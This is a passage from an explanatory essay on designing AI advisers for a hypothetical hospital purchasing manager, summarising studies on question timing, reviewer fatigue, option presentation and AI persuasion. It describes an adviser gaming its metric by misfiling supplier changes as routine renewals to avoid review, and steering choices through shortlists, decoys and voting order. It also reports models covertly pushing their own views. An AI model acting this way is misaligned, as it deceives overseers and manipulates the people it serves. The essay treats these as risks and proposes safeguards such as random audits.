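An agent that learned the goal late did no better than one that never learned it, because it had already spent most of its effort on the wrong thing. Information about inputs stayed useful for longer. These results come from only 18 combinations of task and model for the goal column and 28 for the input column. The pattern was also weaker elsewhere. In code repair, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through still succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. In simulated office work, agents failed so often that the timing of goal information made no clear difference.

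When the models chose whether and when to ask questions, they asked late or not at all. In 100 sessions of simulated office work per model, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may have better timing, but a designer shouldn't count on it without testing them.

These results support asking people to approve a plan early for anything that concerns goals. If the hospital's adviser is preparing to buy infusion pumps, it should ask whether the manager wants a single brand before it collects quotes. A question about which ward's usage figures to use can wait for the afternoon batch. People also reject plans more often than single commands (39% against 3% among Claude Code users), although a plan contains more to object to.

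### Limiting the number of questions

A designer can also limit how many questions an adviser may ask. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested this on customer-service tasks with eight AI models and simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. They counted one unit of burden for each question, plus up to one unit if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was unnecessary.

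Limiting agents to one, two or three questions per task cut the burden by 73%, 52% and 36%, respectively, but preserved only 49%, 71% and 80% of the improvement that came from asking. The agents kept between 86% and 94% of the score they earned with unlimited questions, though agents that asked nothing already earned much of that score. Telling agents to ask sparingly, without a limit, reduced the burden by just 16%.

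The agents chose better questions when they first checked a record of what the user had already said. At the same limits, this check cut the burden by a further 13%. It removed about a fifth of the least valuable questions and only 5% of the most valuable. Without the record, the same kind of check dropped good and bad questions alike. Pointless questions seem to be what tires people. When two annotators compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, they usually found the one with less valuable questions more tiring. The length of the questions hardly mattered.

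A limit does not make an agent ask questions it has missed. In the shopping tasks of *Ask Less, Ask Better*, even agents with no limit discovered only 31% of the requirements users had withheld. The check against the record made this slightly worse, because it sometimes treated the options on a product page as the shopper's own preferences. A hospital adviser could likewise mistake a supplier's standard delivery terms for the terms the manager wanted.

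### Searching, working or asking

Often an adviser could look up the answer instead of asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) works out when it should look the answer up. In its model, several agents share one person, who is a purchasing manager in the running example. Each agent has a task that lacks one requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time, and may have work that doesn't depend on it, such as comparing prices.

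Time passes in periods. In each one, an agent can search the records, do a unit of its other work, or wait. It can also submit a question, which stays open until the person answers it or the agent finds the answer itself. She answers at most one question per period. The model uses these quantities:

- p is the probability that the records contain the answer at all.
- α is the probability that one search finds the answer if it is there.
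- k is the number of searches that have failed so far.
- q(k) is the probability that the next search succeeds after k failures.
- a is the probability that the person is available in any given period.
- w is the cost of each period in which the task remains unfinished.
- c is the cost of one search.
- κ is the cost of interrupting her with a question.
- η is the cost of the time she spends answering it.

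Each failed search makes it more likely that the answer isn't in the records, so the next search is less likely to succeed:

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ).

The numerator is the probability that the answer is there, k searches miss it, and the next one finds it. The denominator is the probability that k searches fail, either because the answer isn't there or because they missed it.

Now suppose an agent has finished its other work and submitted its question, but the person isn't available. It should search while it waits only if

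q(k)(η + w/a) > c.

A successful search saves her the trouble of answering, which is worth η. It also saves the expected wait for her, which is 1/a periods, each worth w. The burden of interrupting her, κ, doesn't appear because the agent has already interrupted her.

In Wang and colleagues' example, p = 0.6, α = 0.5, w = η = 1, a = 0.5 and c = 0.1. A successful search is then worth 1 + 1/0.5 = 3, and the agent should continue while 3q(k) is greater than 0.1.

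| Failed searches (k) | Chance that the next succeeds, q(k) | Expected saving, 3q(k) | Search again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.90 | Yes |
| 1 | 21% | 0.64 | Yes |
| 2 | 14% | 0.41 | Yes |
| 3 | 8% | 0.24 | Yes |
| 4 | 4% | 0.13 | Yes |
| 5 | 2% | 0.07 | No |

The agent gives up after five failures. It should first submit the question immediately if κ is 1.5 or less, after one failure if κ is 3, and after six if κ is 60.

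Wang and colleagues prove that it can be better for an agent with other work to do to ask sooner than an idle one, because it can work while it waits for an answer but not while it searches. Suppose that a single search settles whether the records hold the answer (α = 1), that there is a 50% chance they do, that the person is available half the time, and that every cost is 1 except the cost of searching, which is 0.1. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails, so she answers half the time. An agent with one unit of work left should ask immediately. If she is available, she answers while it works, and if she isn't, it searches. She then answers 75% of the time.

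This strategy depends on the agent being able to withdraw a question when it finds the answer. If it had to stop searching once it asked, the agent with one unit of work would search first, and its average loss would be 3.60 instead of 3.55. The strategy's advantage is tiny here, and it makes the person answer more often. An organisation therefore can't judge an adviser by how rarely it asks. But if the manager's 40 minutes are already full, the designer has to set η high enough to reflect the question the manager would otherwise have answered.

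Withdrawing a question also carries a risk that the model leaves out, because it assumes a successful search always finds the right answer. The hospital's records can show which connector a ward uses, but not whether the hospital should depend on one firm for all its pumps if nobody has decided that yet. For such a question p is zero, so q(k) is also zero, and the adviser should ask without searching. If it instead finds an old email about pumps and withdraws the question, it has answered for her. The adviser should give her a list of the questions it withdrew, with the record that settled each one.

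### Questions that compete for one person

Wang and colleagues prove that when several questions are open, answering them from highest to lowest priority score doesn't always give the best order, whatever the score, if it is based only on each question's own task. In their example, the person is always available, and one search reveals whether the records hold the answer. Searching carries a penalty of 0.01, and asking and answering carry penalties of 0.05 each.

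| Task | Cost of delay per period | Chance that the answer is in the records |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, she should answer A first, for an expected total loss of 6.10, compared with 6.135 if she starts with B. If C is also waiting, she should answer B first, for an expected total loss of 7.36, compared with 7.65 if she starts with A. The order changes because A's agent can probably find its own answer while she deals with B, which leaves her free for C in the next period. If she starts with A, both B and C will probably have to wait for her.

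Wang and colleagues choose an order without solving the whole problem. They calculate the loss on each task if it had the person to itself, and the loss on each pair of tasks if they shared her. The difference is the extra loss from sharing her attention. Suppose she is available half the time and two agents can do nothing until she answers, with one losing 4 per period of delay and the other losing 1. She should first answer the agent that loses 4. The other then waits an extra two periods on average, so the extra loss is 2. Their policy adds up these extra losses and chooses the plan for the next period with the lowest total.

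In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this policy's loss was on average only 0.07% higher than that of the best possible policy. Its loss was 18% lower than with always asking the most urgent question, 29% lower than with searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than with asking in random order. Most of that gain came from weighing searching against asking for each task. The full policy reduced loss by only 1.1% more than a version that did this but ignored how tasks compete for the person's attention. Coordination mattered more as the number of tasks grew, and with 48 tasks it reduced loss by 12%.

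Wang and colleagues also gave AI agents invented purchasing tasks, in which they had to find the cheapest of four suppliers that met an unstated delivery limit. A script played the manager and always answered correctly. When the manager was available only a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, coordination saved 11% on average, though the result varied widely across ten sets of tasks.

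The model makes the same assumption. Every answer is correct, so the person's fortieth answer is as good as her first. She also never answers several questions in one sitting, so a designer can't use the model to decide how large a batch should be.

### When the reviewer tires

If answers get worse as questions accumulate, asking about everything may be less safe than asking about some things. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many of them deliberately hard to judge. A guard, made of fixed rules and an AI model, gave each action a risk score. It let actions below a threshold go ahead and referred the rest to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action was

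r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of actions referred so far and C is the number she can review before she starts to tire. If C is 25, she catches every dangerous action among the first 25, half of them by the fiftieth, and one in five from the sixty-fifth onwards.

| Reviews before she tires (C) | Safest share to refer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
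|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The safest policy is for the guard to refer an intermediate share of actions to the reviewer. If it refers too few, it lets dangerous ones through itself, and if it refers too many, she is tired by the time the dangerous ones reach her.

Turan's paper acknowledges that its fatigue curve is assumed, not measured in people. The result depends on that curve, since a perfect reviewer who never tired would be safest reviewing everything. The paper may also greatly overestimate how well people review when fresh. Its fresh reviewer catches everything, while the testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped about 17% of planted commands early in a session. If people start that low, referring fewer actions to them won't be enough to make their review reliable.

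Turan takes the idea that the system itself tires the reviewer from FALCON, an earlier fatigue-aware method by Zhang and colleagues. Their simulated expert becomes more accurate during a warm-up, then less accurate along an S-shaped curve. In one set of tests, accuracy starts between 70% and 90%, peaks between 80% and 100%, and can eventually fall to between 40% and 50%. Zhang and colleagues trained FALCON on many such curves so that it wouldn't need to know a particular expert's curve. They took the general shape from psychological research but, like Turan, simulated the experts' fatigue.

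Real reviewers don't always follow such a curve. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed how 360 experts read mammograms from more than a million women in England. The experts set their own pace and took breaks when they chose. As they read 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, the share of cancers they found didn't fall. The share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, and they became faster.

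Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the experts became more reluctant to call a woman back, not better at seeing cancer. In a Norwegian study they discuss, false alarms also fell over a long session, but the number of cancers found fell too, by about 5% over the first 100 cases. A purchasing manager who grows more reluctant to object as she works through a batch might stop rejecting good orders or start approving bad ones. By contrast, the 197 radiologists in the study described earlier raised more false alarms late in the morning than early.

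Long batches therefore aren't always harmful. The English experts were reading one kind of image, at their own speed, in work they had trained for. That supports giving the manager batches of similar questions at a time she chooses. It gives much less support to sending her a stream of assorted approvals between phone calls, and the hospital would have to measure how her fatigue builds during that kind of work.

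### Forty minutes at the hospital

The invented manager has 40 minutes for 240 matters. Suppose that standing rules cover 200 of them, such as renewals of familiar items from the same supplier within 3% of the last price. Another 34 need a decision, but the adviser can reduce them to four policy questions:

- Twelve are about substitutes for dressings that are out of stock.
- Nine are about paying extra for weekend delivery.
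- Eight are about price rises slightly above the 3% limit.
- Five are about wards that want items outside the catalogue.

The last six matters have nothing in common, so the adviser asks about them singly.

| How the manager decides | Matters | Questions today | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing rules | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy questions | 34 | 4 | 16 |
| Single questions | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Total | 240 | 10 | 40 |

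The adviser might ask about the change of antibiotic supplier at nine o'clock, because she needs time to reach a pharmacist. The policy questions could follow in one batch, before she is tired, since a careless answer about dressings would affect twelve orders. A single order with a deadline next week can come last or wait until tomorrow. If the adviser has to interrupt her about a catheter at ten to five, it should first move another question to the next day, because the schedule has no slack.

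The table leaves out the time the manager spends writing the rules. If she rushes, she may write them too broadly, as many Claude Code users did when they let it run almost any command.

### Hidden exceptions and misfiled orders

The substitute for one of the twelve dressings might contain latex, and the ward that ordered it might have a patient with a latex allergy. If the adviser asks whether to accept substitutes of the same size for up to 10% more, the manager may reasonably say yes and approve the latex one too. Bundled warnings contributed similarly to a bank's trading error, which a later section describes.

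Large groups are likely to contain something she would reject. If 5% of the adviser's proposals are wrong for the hospital, and the errors fall independently, a group of 12 has a 46% chance of containing at least one wrong proposal (1 − 0.95¹²), and a group of 34 has an 83% chance. The adviser should therefore group orders only when she would approve or reject all of them for the same reason, and it should show her how they differ in material, ward and supplier. She also needs to be able to remove one order without rejecting the others.

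The adviser causes a more serious problem if it puts matters in the wrong category, because she won't see any order it files under a standing rule. If its developers reward it for interrupting her less, it may learn to describe a change of supplier as a renewal, even though nobody intended this. Her 40 minutes would still look well spent, because the ten questions that reached her would all be sensible.

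One protection is to write the rules in terms that the purchasing system can check without the adviser, such as the item code, the supplier and the price. "Routine" is a poor condition for a rule because the adviser decides what it means. But a checkable rule can miss something important, such as a new material under an old item code, so she needs to look at some of the 200 orders herself. The purchasing system should pick them at random from its own records, so the adviser can't influence the choice or know it in advance.

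Checking two orders a day at four minutes each would take eight minutes, a fifth of her time. She would check 40 in a month of 20 working days. If the adviser wrongly files 10% of the 200 daily orders, and she recognises 90% of such errors when she spends four minutes on each order, she has a 98% chance of finding at least one during the month (1 − 0.91⁴⁰). If it wrongly files only 2%, or four orders a day, her chance is 52%. Checking two orders a day would therefore reveal a serious failure soon, but could miss a small one for months.

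Checking ten orders a day would find problems sooner, but it would take all 40 minutes. Checking even two would mean giving up two of her ten questions or asking a colleague to do the checking. She may be able to recover that time by turning her answers to the policy questions, about dressings and weekend delivery, into standing rules. If similar orders come up tomorrow, the adviser will then have two fewer questions to ask, which frees the eight minutes needed for the sample.

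## Presenting the options

In a hypothetical hospital, an AI adviser compares fifty offers from antibiotic suppliers and picks three to show the purchasing manager. She has four minutes to choose among them.

### Fifty offers, three on the list

An adviser that knows the manager's tastes can lead her to any of the fifty offers except the two she would rank last. It only has to give her a shortlist of three, with the offer it wants her to take beside two that she likes less, and she will feel that she chose freely.

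She still needs the shortlist. If the adviser picked three offers at random, her favourite would be among them only 6% of the time, and the best of the three would on average be about her thirteenth choice. She needs an adviser that knows what she wants, but it could also use that knowledge to steer her.

A manager's approvals won't reveal whether an AI adviser shares her preferences or overlooks the alternatives. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) models an AI that may misread a list before recommending something from it. The AI may overlook some options, or add one that isn't on the list, and it then picks the one it ranks highest among those it considers. The paper shows that several different rankings can produce the same recommendations, so an AI can recommend what a person wants every time without sharing her preferences. For example, an adviser that recommends the manager's favourite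 glove supplier every month may rank the suppliers as she does, or it may never consider any other firm.

An overseer can also use the model to test how the adviser ranks options, by giving the adviser a short list and then a longer one that includes everything on the first. If the adviser picks firm Y from the short list and firm X from the long one, it ranks X above Y. This follows from the model's main assumption, that an AI that considers an option on a short list also considers it on a longer one. A real language model may break that assumption by losing track of an item in a long document.

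Each option on a shortlist also affects how a buyer sees the others. One infusion pump might cost $2,000 and have four faults a year, while another costs $3,000 and has two. Many buyers would hesitate between them. The adviser could then add a third pump that costs $3,200 and has three faults a year. Nobody should buy it, because the $3,000 pump is cheaper and more reliable, but including it makes the $3,000 pump look better. Marketing researchers call the third pump a decoy.

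Framing can have a similar effect without adding anything. A firm that makes 97% of its deliveries on time makes 3% of them late. A saving of $20,000 a year sounds large, but if the hospital spends $10 million a year on drugs, it is 0.2% of that. The adviser can give both versions in one line, and it should describe every option in the same terms.

The order in which people see information also affects their judgment. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to judge four products they might buy for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. Each person saw the product description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and the reviews themselves, in either order. The researchers had rewritten some summaries to reverse their verdict. Whichever source came first anchored people's judgment, and only the reviews could shift an opinion already formed from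 the other source. Negative summaries moved people more than positive ones. People rated the reviews as more helpful, even where the summaries had influenced them more.

The participants in this experiment didn't spend their own money, and the experiment tested the order of sources, not the order of products on a list. Still, it gives the hospital a rule that is easy to follow. If the manager reads the nurses' comments about a pump before the adviser's summary, the summary should influence her less, without any loss in the influence of the comments.

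The evidence about the order of the options is weaker. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered hard questions after seeing the AI's two most likely answers. In one group of questions, the right answer was often the AI's second suggestion, which may mean that people fixed on the first and discounted the second.

### A committee that goes round in circles

When the principal is a group, the order of votes can decide the outcome even if every member knows all the options and isn't swayed by how they are presented. For example, the hospital might leave the choice between pumps A, B and C to a doctor, a nurse and a finance officer.

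| Member | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | A | B | C |
| Nurse | B | C | A |
| Finance officer | C | A | B |

The doctor and the finance officer prefer pump A to B, the doctor and the nurse prefer B to C, and the nurse and the finance officer prefer C to A. Each pump therefore loses to one of the others by two votes to one, so the committee as a whole has no favourite.

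If the adviser proposes two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining pump, it can produce any result:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

The pump that enters last always wins, but members can change this by looking ahead. When A faces B first, the doctor can see that A would then lose to C, the pump he likes least. He does better to vote for B, which then beats C. If all three members reason this way, each of the three voting orders produces a different winner, so whoever sets the order still picks the winner.

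Such cycles may be uncommon. If every ranking were equally likely, three people choosing among three options would produce one about 6% of the time. But an adviser that has read the members' emails may know their rankings before they vote, and it could then propose a voting order that suits it and looks like routine administration.

The committee can protect itself by having each member rank all three pumps at once. The adviser then reports the result of every pairing, including any cycle. The members should also agree on a rule for breaking a cycle, such as buying the cheapest pump, before they see the rankings. Otherwise each member will argue for the rule that favours their preferred pump.

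### One recommendation or several advocates

An adviser can influence a choice most obviously by recommending an option. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people made a forecast, saw a recommendation and then gave a final forecast. On average, people put 65% of the weight on the recommendation when it came from a company's AI, and 55% when it came from a personal AI or a human expert. When they saw recommendations from both AIs, they put 37% of the weight on the company's, 28% on the personal AI's and 35% on their own first forecast. Adding the personal AI therefore seems to have reduced the company AI's influence without reducing the weight people put on their own forecast. These estimates are rough, and the 65% could plausibly be anywhere between 42% and 79%.

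People who organise human staff have long disagreed about whether a decision-maker should hear from one adviser or several. During the Second World War, the US Army taught "completed staff work", in which a staff officer studies a problem, consults whoever he needs to, and brings his chief a single finished solution that the chief only has to approve or reject. The officer should be willing to stake his reputation on that solution.

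In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed a system for making American foreign policy that he called multiple advocacy. Advisers who favour different options argue for them in front of the president, while a neutral manager makes sure that the weaker sides have enough staff and information to compete. George thought this would work only if the advocates had roughly equal resources, the president took part, and there was enough time for debate.

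The hospital's manager has four minutes. At the reading speed used earlier, about 240 words a minute, she can read a finished recommendation of 300 words in 75 seconds and have nearly three minutes left to think. But she sees only what the adviser chose to include, and she can do little except sign or refuse. Reading 300 words from each of three advocates would take three minutes and 45 seconds, leaving her 15 seconds to decide between them.

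For most of her decisions, completed staff work is the better choice. For the few that could go badly wrong, she has time for a compromise, which is a 200-word recommendation and 100 words from an opponent. A hospital can carry out part of George's scheme cheaply by running a second copy of the AI adviser and giving it the same documents. However, two copies of one model may well overlook the same supplier, so their disagreement could be less thorough than it looks.

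### Arguing a side and giving advice

An adviser's own leanings can also affect how it presents a question that has no correct answer. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Advising or Convincing?* with six models and 220 contested questions: 50 each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software choices, and 20 on how far people should rely on AI.

The researchers first made each model choose a side, six times per question, and counted the side it picked more often as its own position. The term describes how the model answers when it has to choose, not what it believes. Then, in fresh sessions, they made three other kinds of request:

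- An advocacy request asked for the strongest argument for a given side.
- A hypothetical request presented a question that someone had put to the user, said which way the user leaned, and asked for help thinking it through.
- An advice request did the same for a decision that the user personally had to make.

They made each request for both sides of every question. Two other AI models scored every reply from −4 to +4, where a positive score means that the reply supports the tested model's own position. Let s₁ be the score when the user leans towards that position and s₂ the score when the user leans against it. The two measured influences are

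own influence = (s₁ + s₂)/2

ask influence = (s₁ − s₂)/2.

A model that always backs the user scores +4 when the user agrees with its own position and −4 when the user disagrees, which gives an own influence of 0 and an ask influence of 4. A model that always backs its own position, whatever the user thinks, has an own influence of 4 and an ask influence of 0. In one example, Claude Sonnet 5's own position was that it is acceptable to ask a friend how much rent they pay. Its reply scored +1.5 when the user agreed and +2.0 when the user disagreed. Its own influence was therefore 1.75 and its ask influence −0.25, so both users got much the same advice.

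When the researchers asked for advocacy, all six models argued either side at nearly full strength. Ask influence averaged 3.87, and own influence was close to zero. With hypothetical requests, every model followed the user less and its own position more. When users asked for advice on their own decisions, ask influence fell by another half point on average, while own influence stayed about the same.

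The models differed most in how they did this. These are the results for hypothetical requests about public policy:

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

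Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly built on the user's view, while Grok often overrode it. Sonnet and Muse usually reached no verdict, but when they had to choose a side, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%. All six pushed their own positions more than four times as hard on moral questions as on policy. Since every model could argue either side on request, Pradhan and colleagues conclude that developers set these differences in training, deliberately or not.

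In the study's hypothetical requests, 31% of replies criticised the user's stated position one-sidedly, and 85% of those didn't disclose that the model had a view of its own. Replies criticised the user's view 46% of the time when it conflicted with the model's own and 16% when it matched.

The 85% figure covers only the hypothetical requests. For users' own decisions, models stated a view as their own somewhat more often (in 15% of all replies, compared with 8% for the hypothetical requests). Some of the replies behind the 85% still made their disagreement obvious. Grok, for example, began every reply about cancelling student debt with "No", but it hardly ever presented its verdicts as its own opinion. Hidden steering is more worrying, because a user who gets a list of seemingly neutral considerations has no reason to discount it. Sonnet disclosed its view in 42% of its critical replies,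 so a model can criticise a user's position and still be open about having its own view.

Pradhan and colleagues also examined the internal activity of three of the models. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier of that activity, to identify the model's own side. On policy questions, the probe was right about Ministral 88% of the time, compared with a baseline of 53%, even though Ministral's replies followed the user almost perfectly. When the researchers pushed the internal activity against the model's own side, the hypothetical replies of Ministral and Qwen switched sides, but their advocacy hardly changed. The full-strength push garbled about half of Ministral's replies, but a push half as strong moved them in the same direction and left 96% readable.

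AI models did all the scoring, with no human ratings to check them against. Every user stated a leaning in a single English message, so a purchasing manager who talks to her adviser for months may get different treatment. The hospital can run the test itself by asking the adviser about one brand of pump in two fresh sessions, stating a leaning towards it in one and against it in the other.

### Why agreeing is no cure

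A developer could stop an adviser from steering people by training it to support whatever they already think. Ministral came close to this on policy. Such an adviser would give the manager a good case for switching to the new antibiotic supplier or staying with the old one, whichever she already leans towards. Because she would hear a good case either way, hearing one is no evidence of which supplier is better. She still becomes more confident, and she may spend less of her four minutes looking for problems.

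An adviser told to think independently may not do so once it knows what the person thinks. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave physicians a version of GPT-4 that was supposed to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% of the time when it hadn't.

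The adviser should finish its analysis and save it before learning which way the manager leans. If it later changes its recommendation, it should tell her why. A new fact from her is a good reason to change it, but her preference is a good reason only on matters of value, where it is what the adviser needs to know.

### Who should judge first

Tsai's concern about advice that comes too early suggests that the person should decide before she hears from the adviser. The evidence on whether deciding first improves accuracy is less clear.

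The trial by Everett and colleagues compared the two orders with 70 American physicians. Some saw the AI's opinion first. Others worked through the case with ordinary resources, then saw the AI's opinion and could revise their answers. The second group scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion and 82% after, while the physicians who saw it first scored 85%. The three-point difference could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

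The AI alone scored close to 90%, and nobody had planted errors in its advice. Under those conditions, anything that makes people follow the AI more closely will raise their scores, so the trial can't show which order is better for catching an adviser's mistakes.

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues ran three experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. In one version, people decided alone and saw the AI's advice only if it disagreed with them. They were less likely to follow the advice than people who saw it from the start, and more confident when they rejected bad advice, but they also rejected more good advice. Asking people to commit first seems to make them more stubborn in general, without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

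For a question of fact that the adviser usually gets right, the manager might as well see its answer first. Judging first makes more sense when the answer depends on what she values, or when a mistake would be serious enough to justify losing some good advice. Judging first needn't add much time. Everett's physicians spent about a minute more on an eleven-minute case when they judged first, though that difference could be due to chance. A proportional increase on a four-minute decision would be about 20 seconds.

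For its few largest purchases, the hospital could have the manager and the adviser decide separately. If they agreed, the purchase would go ahead. Otherwise, a pharmacist or another colleague would settle it.

### An adviser that sometimes says nothing

The adviser can also give no recommendation. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people respond to this. They had 455 people make eight decisions about personal finance. For each one, people chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their answer. One group got advice every time. The researchers told the other group beforehand that the AI would advise only when it judged advice useful. For that group, they picked two of the middle four decisions at random and displayed "No advice available" on those. They then counted how often people switched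 to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when both groups got advice.

| How people rated their own financial skill | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention raised acceptance by 15.1 points among the self-rated experts and lowered it by 5.3 points among the others, though that drop could be due to chance. The two groups clearly responded differently, and the difference depended on how skilled people thought they were, not on how often they were right.

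Constant advice appears to have tired the experts, even though all of it was sound. Abstention doesn't seem to have made them keener on advice. Among experts whose first answer was wrong, the two groups accepted advice about equally often before the first abstention (57% with constant advice and 61% with abstention). Later the rate fell to 41% with constant advice and was 67% with abstention.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the mental burden of weighing one recommendation after another. The experts reported about 20% less burden when the AI sometimes abstained, but the researchers estimate that this explains only about 2.3 points of the increase in acceptance, so something else must explain most of it. The group with constant advice also got two recommendations to switch to an alternative, even if they had already chosen a good option, which may have annoyed them. But the researchers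 found no sign that more disagreement led to less acceptance.

An experienced purchasing manager may therefore pay more attention to her adviser's warnings if it doesn't comment on every order. A new manager may want a recommendation each time. But a designer shouldn't treat higher acceptance as the goal. Accepting the advice never did any harm in this experiment, but a hospital adviser is sometimes wrong. Strategic silence could make its bad advice more persuasive too.

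### How persuasive an AI can be

An AI that sets out to persuade can do so better than most people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on nearly 19,000 text conversations, most about British policy. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI or a human. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. In a separate test, an AI increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

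The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and false claims appeared to work about as well as true ones. The effect also faded, dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again, typically ten months later.

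Influence in everyday use can be much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a general-purpose chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against some participants' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

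The quiet version had little effect, partly because the chatbot rarely brought up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to influence never saw it mentioned. But even among people who received the arguments, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations. People also noticed a difference, since they rated this chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

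The purchasing manager's position falls between these experiments. Her adviser doesn't have to wait for its subject to come up, because every conversation is about purchasing. But she knows the field and can ring the wards, and nobody has instructed the adviser to change her mind. A limit on length should help in any case, because an adviser with one page can't overwhelm her with claims, though it can still choose which ones to include. And if it controls the shortlist, it may get the result it favours without persuading her.

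### An option sheet for the antibiotic

This invented sheet puts the supplier decision on one page. The manager can read it in about a minute and a half.

| Part | What the manager sees |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which firm should supply this antibiotic when the contract ends in 30 days? |
| How the adviser chose | It checked 50 offers against your rules: right strength and form, delivery within 48 hours, no dearer than now. Three passed. |
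| What it dropped | 31 had the wrong strength or form, 9 were too slow and 7 cost more. Nearest miss: Firm D would save $24,000 a year but takes 72 hours. |
| Options, cheapest first | Firm B: saves $20,000 a year, new labels. Firm C: saves $6,000, same labels as now. Present firm: no saving, no change. |
| Your first leaning | Mark one, or "none of these", before you open the recommendation. |
| Recommendation | Choose Firm B if a pharmacist confirms that the wards won't confuse the labels. Otherwise choose Firm C. The adviser puts the chance of no trouble at 90%. Two weeks of checking would cost about $770 in lost savings. |
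| Best case against | A mix-up could hurt patients and cost $100,000, five years of savings. Firm C avoids the new labels and gives up only $14,000 a year. |
| What would change it | The pharmacist finds a similar label in the same cupboard, or the present firm matches Firm B's price. |
| None of these | Change the rules, or ask for a new search. You needn't give a reason. The present firm keeps supplying you for the 30 days left on its contract. |

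The line about Firm D lets the manager question the 48-hour limit as well as the result. She may have set that limit for emergency drugs and never meant it to apply to an antibiotic that the hospital stocks for weeks. If she saw only the three offers that passed, she wouldn't know that the limit had excluded Firm D.

The recommendation depends heavily on the pharmacist's check. On the earlier figures, switching to Firm B without that check is worth $8,000 on average, before counting any harm to patients. That is only $2,000 more than Firm C offers, and Firm C is much less risky.

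The case against the adviser's recommendation should be written in a separate session. The hospital can open a fresh one, provide the same documents and ask for the strongest argument against Firm B. Results from Pradhan and colleagues suggest this is better than using the same session, because the models they tested argued an assigned side at nearly full strength but let their own positions affect their advice.

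That argument should start from what the manager cares about. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people three AI advisers' replies to everyday dilemmas and asked which adviser they would consult. The largest share, 40%, chose the adviser that reasoned from the person's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. The researchers used a questionnaire to infer which decision each person's values favoured, so some people may have chosen this adviser because they agreed with its recommendation. Still, a manager who worries most about patient safety will learn more from an objection about patient safety than from one about price.

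"None of these" needs a prominent place, because people tend to stop withholding judgment once an AI has given them an answer. In an experiment from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people withheld judgment 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice to only 7%. The sheet therefore offers "none of these" before the manager opens the recommendation, and again at the end. It also provides for the present firm to keep supplying the antibiotic in the meantime, since she could hardly refuse all three offers if that left the wards without the drug.

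## Choosing what happens when no answer comes

The antibiotic sheet lets the manager mark "none of these", but she may never open it. She has 40 minutes a day for these decisions, and she is sometimes in meetings, on holiday or ill. A fast adviser should expect silence more often than an answer, so she needs to decide in advance what it does when she doesn't reply.

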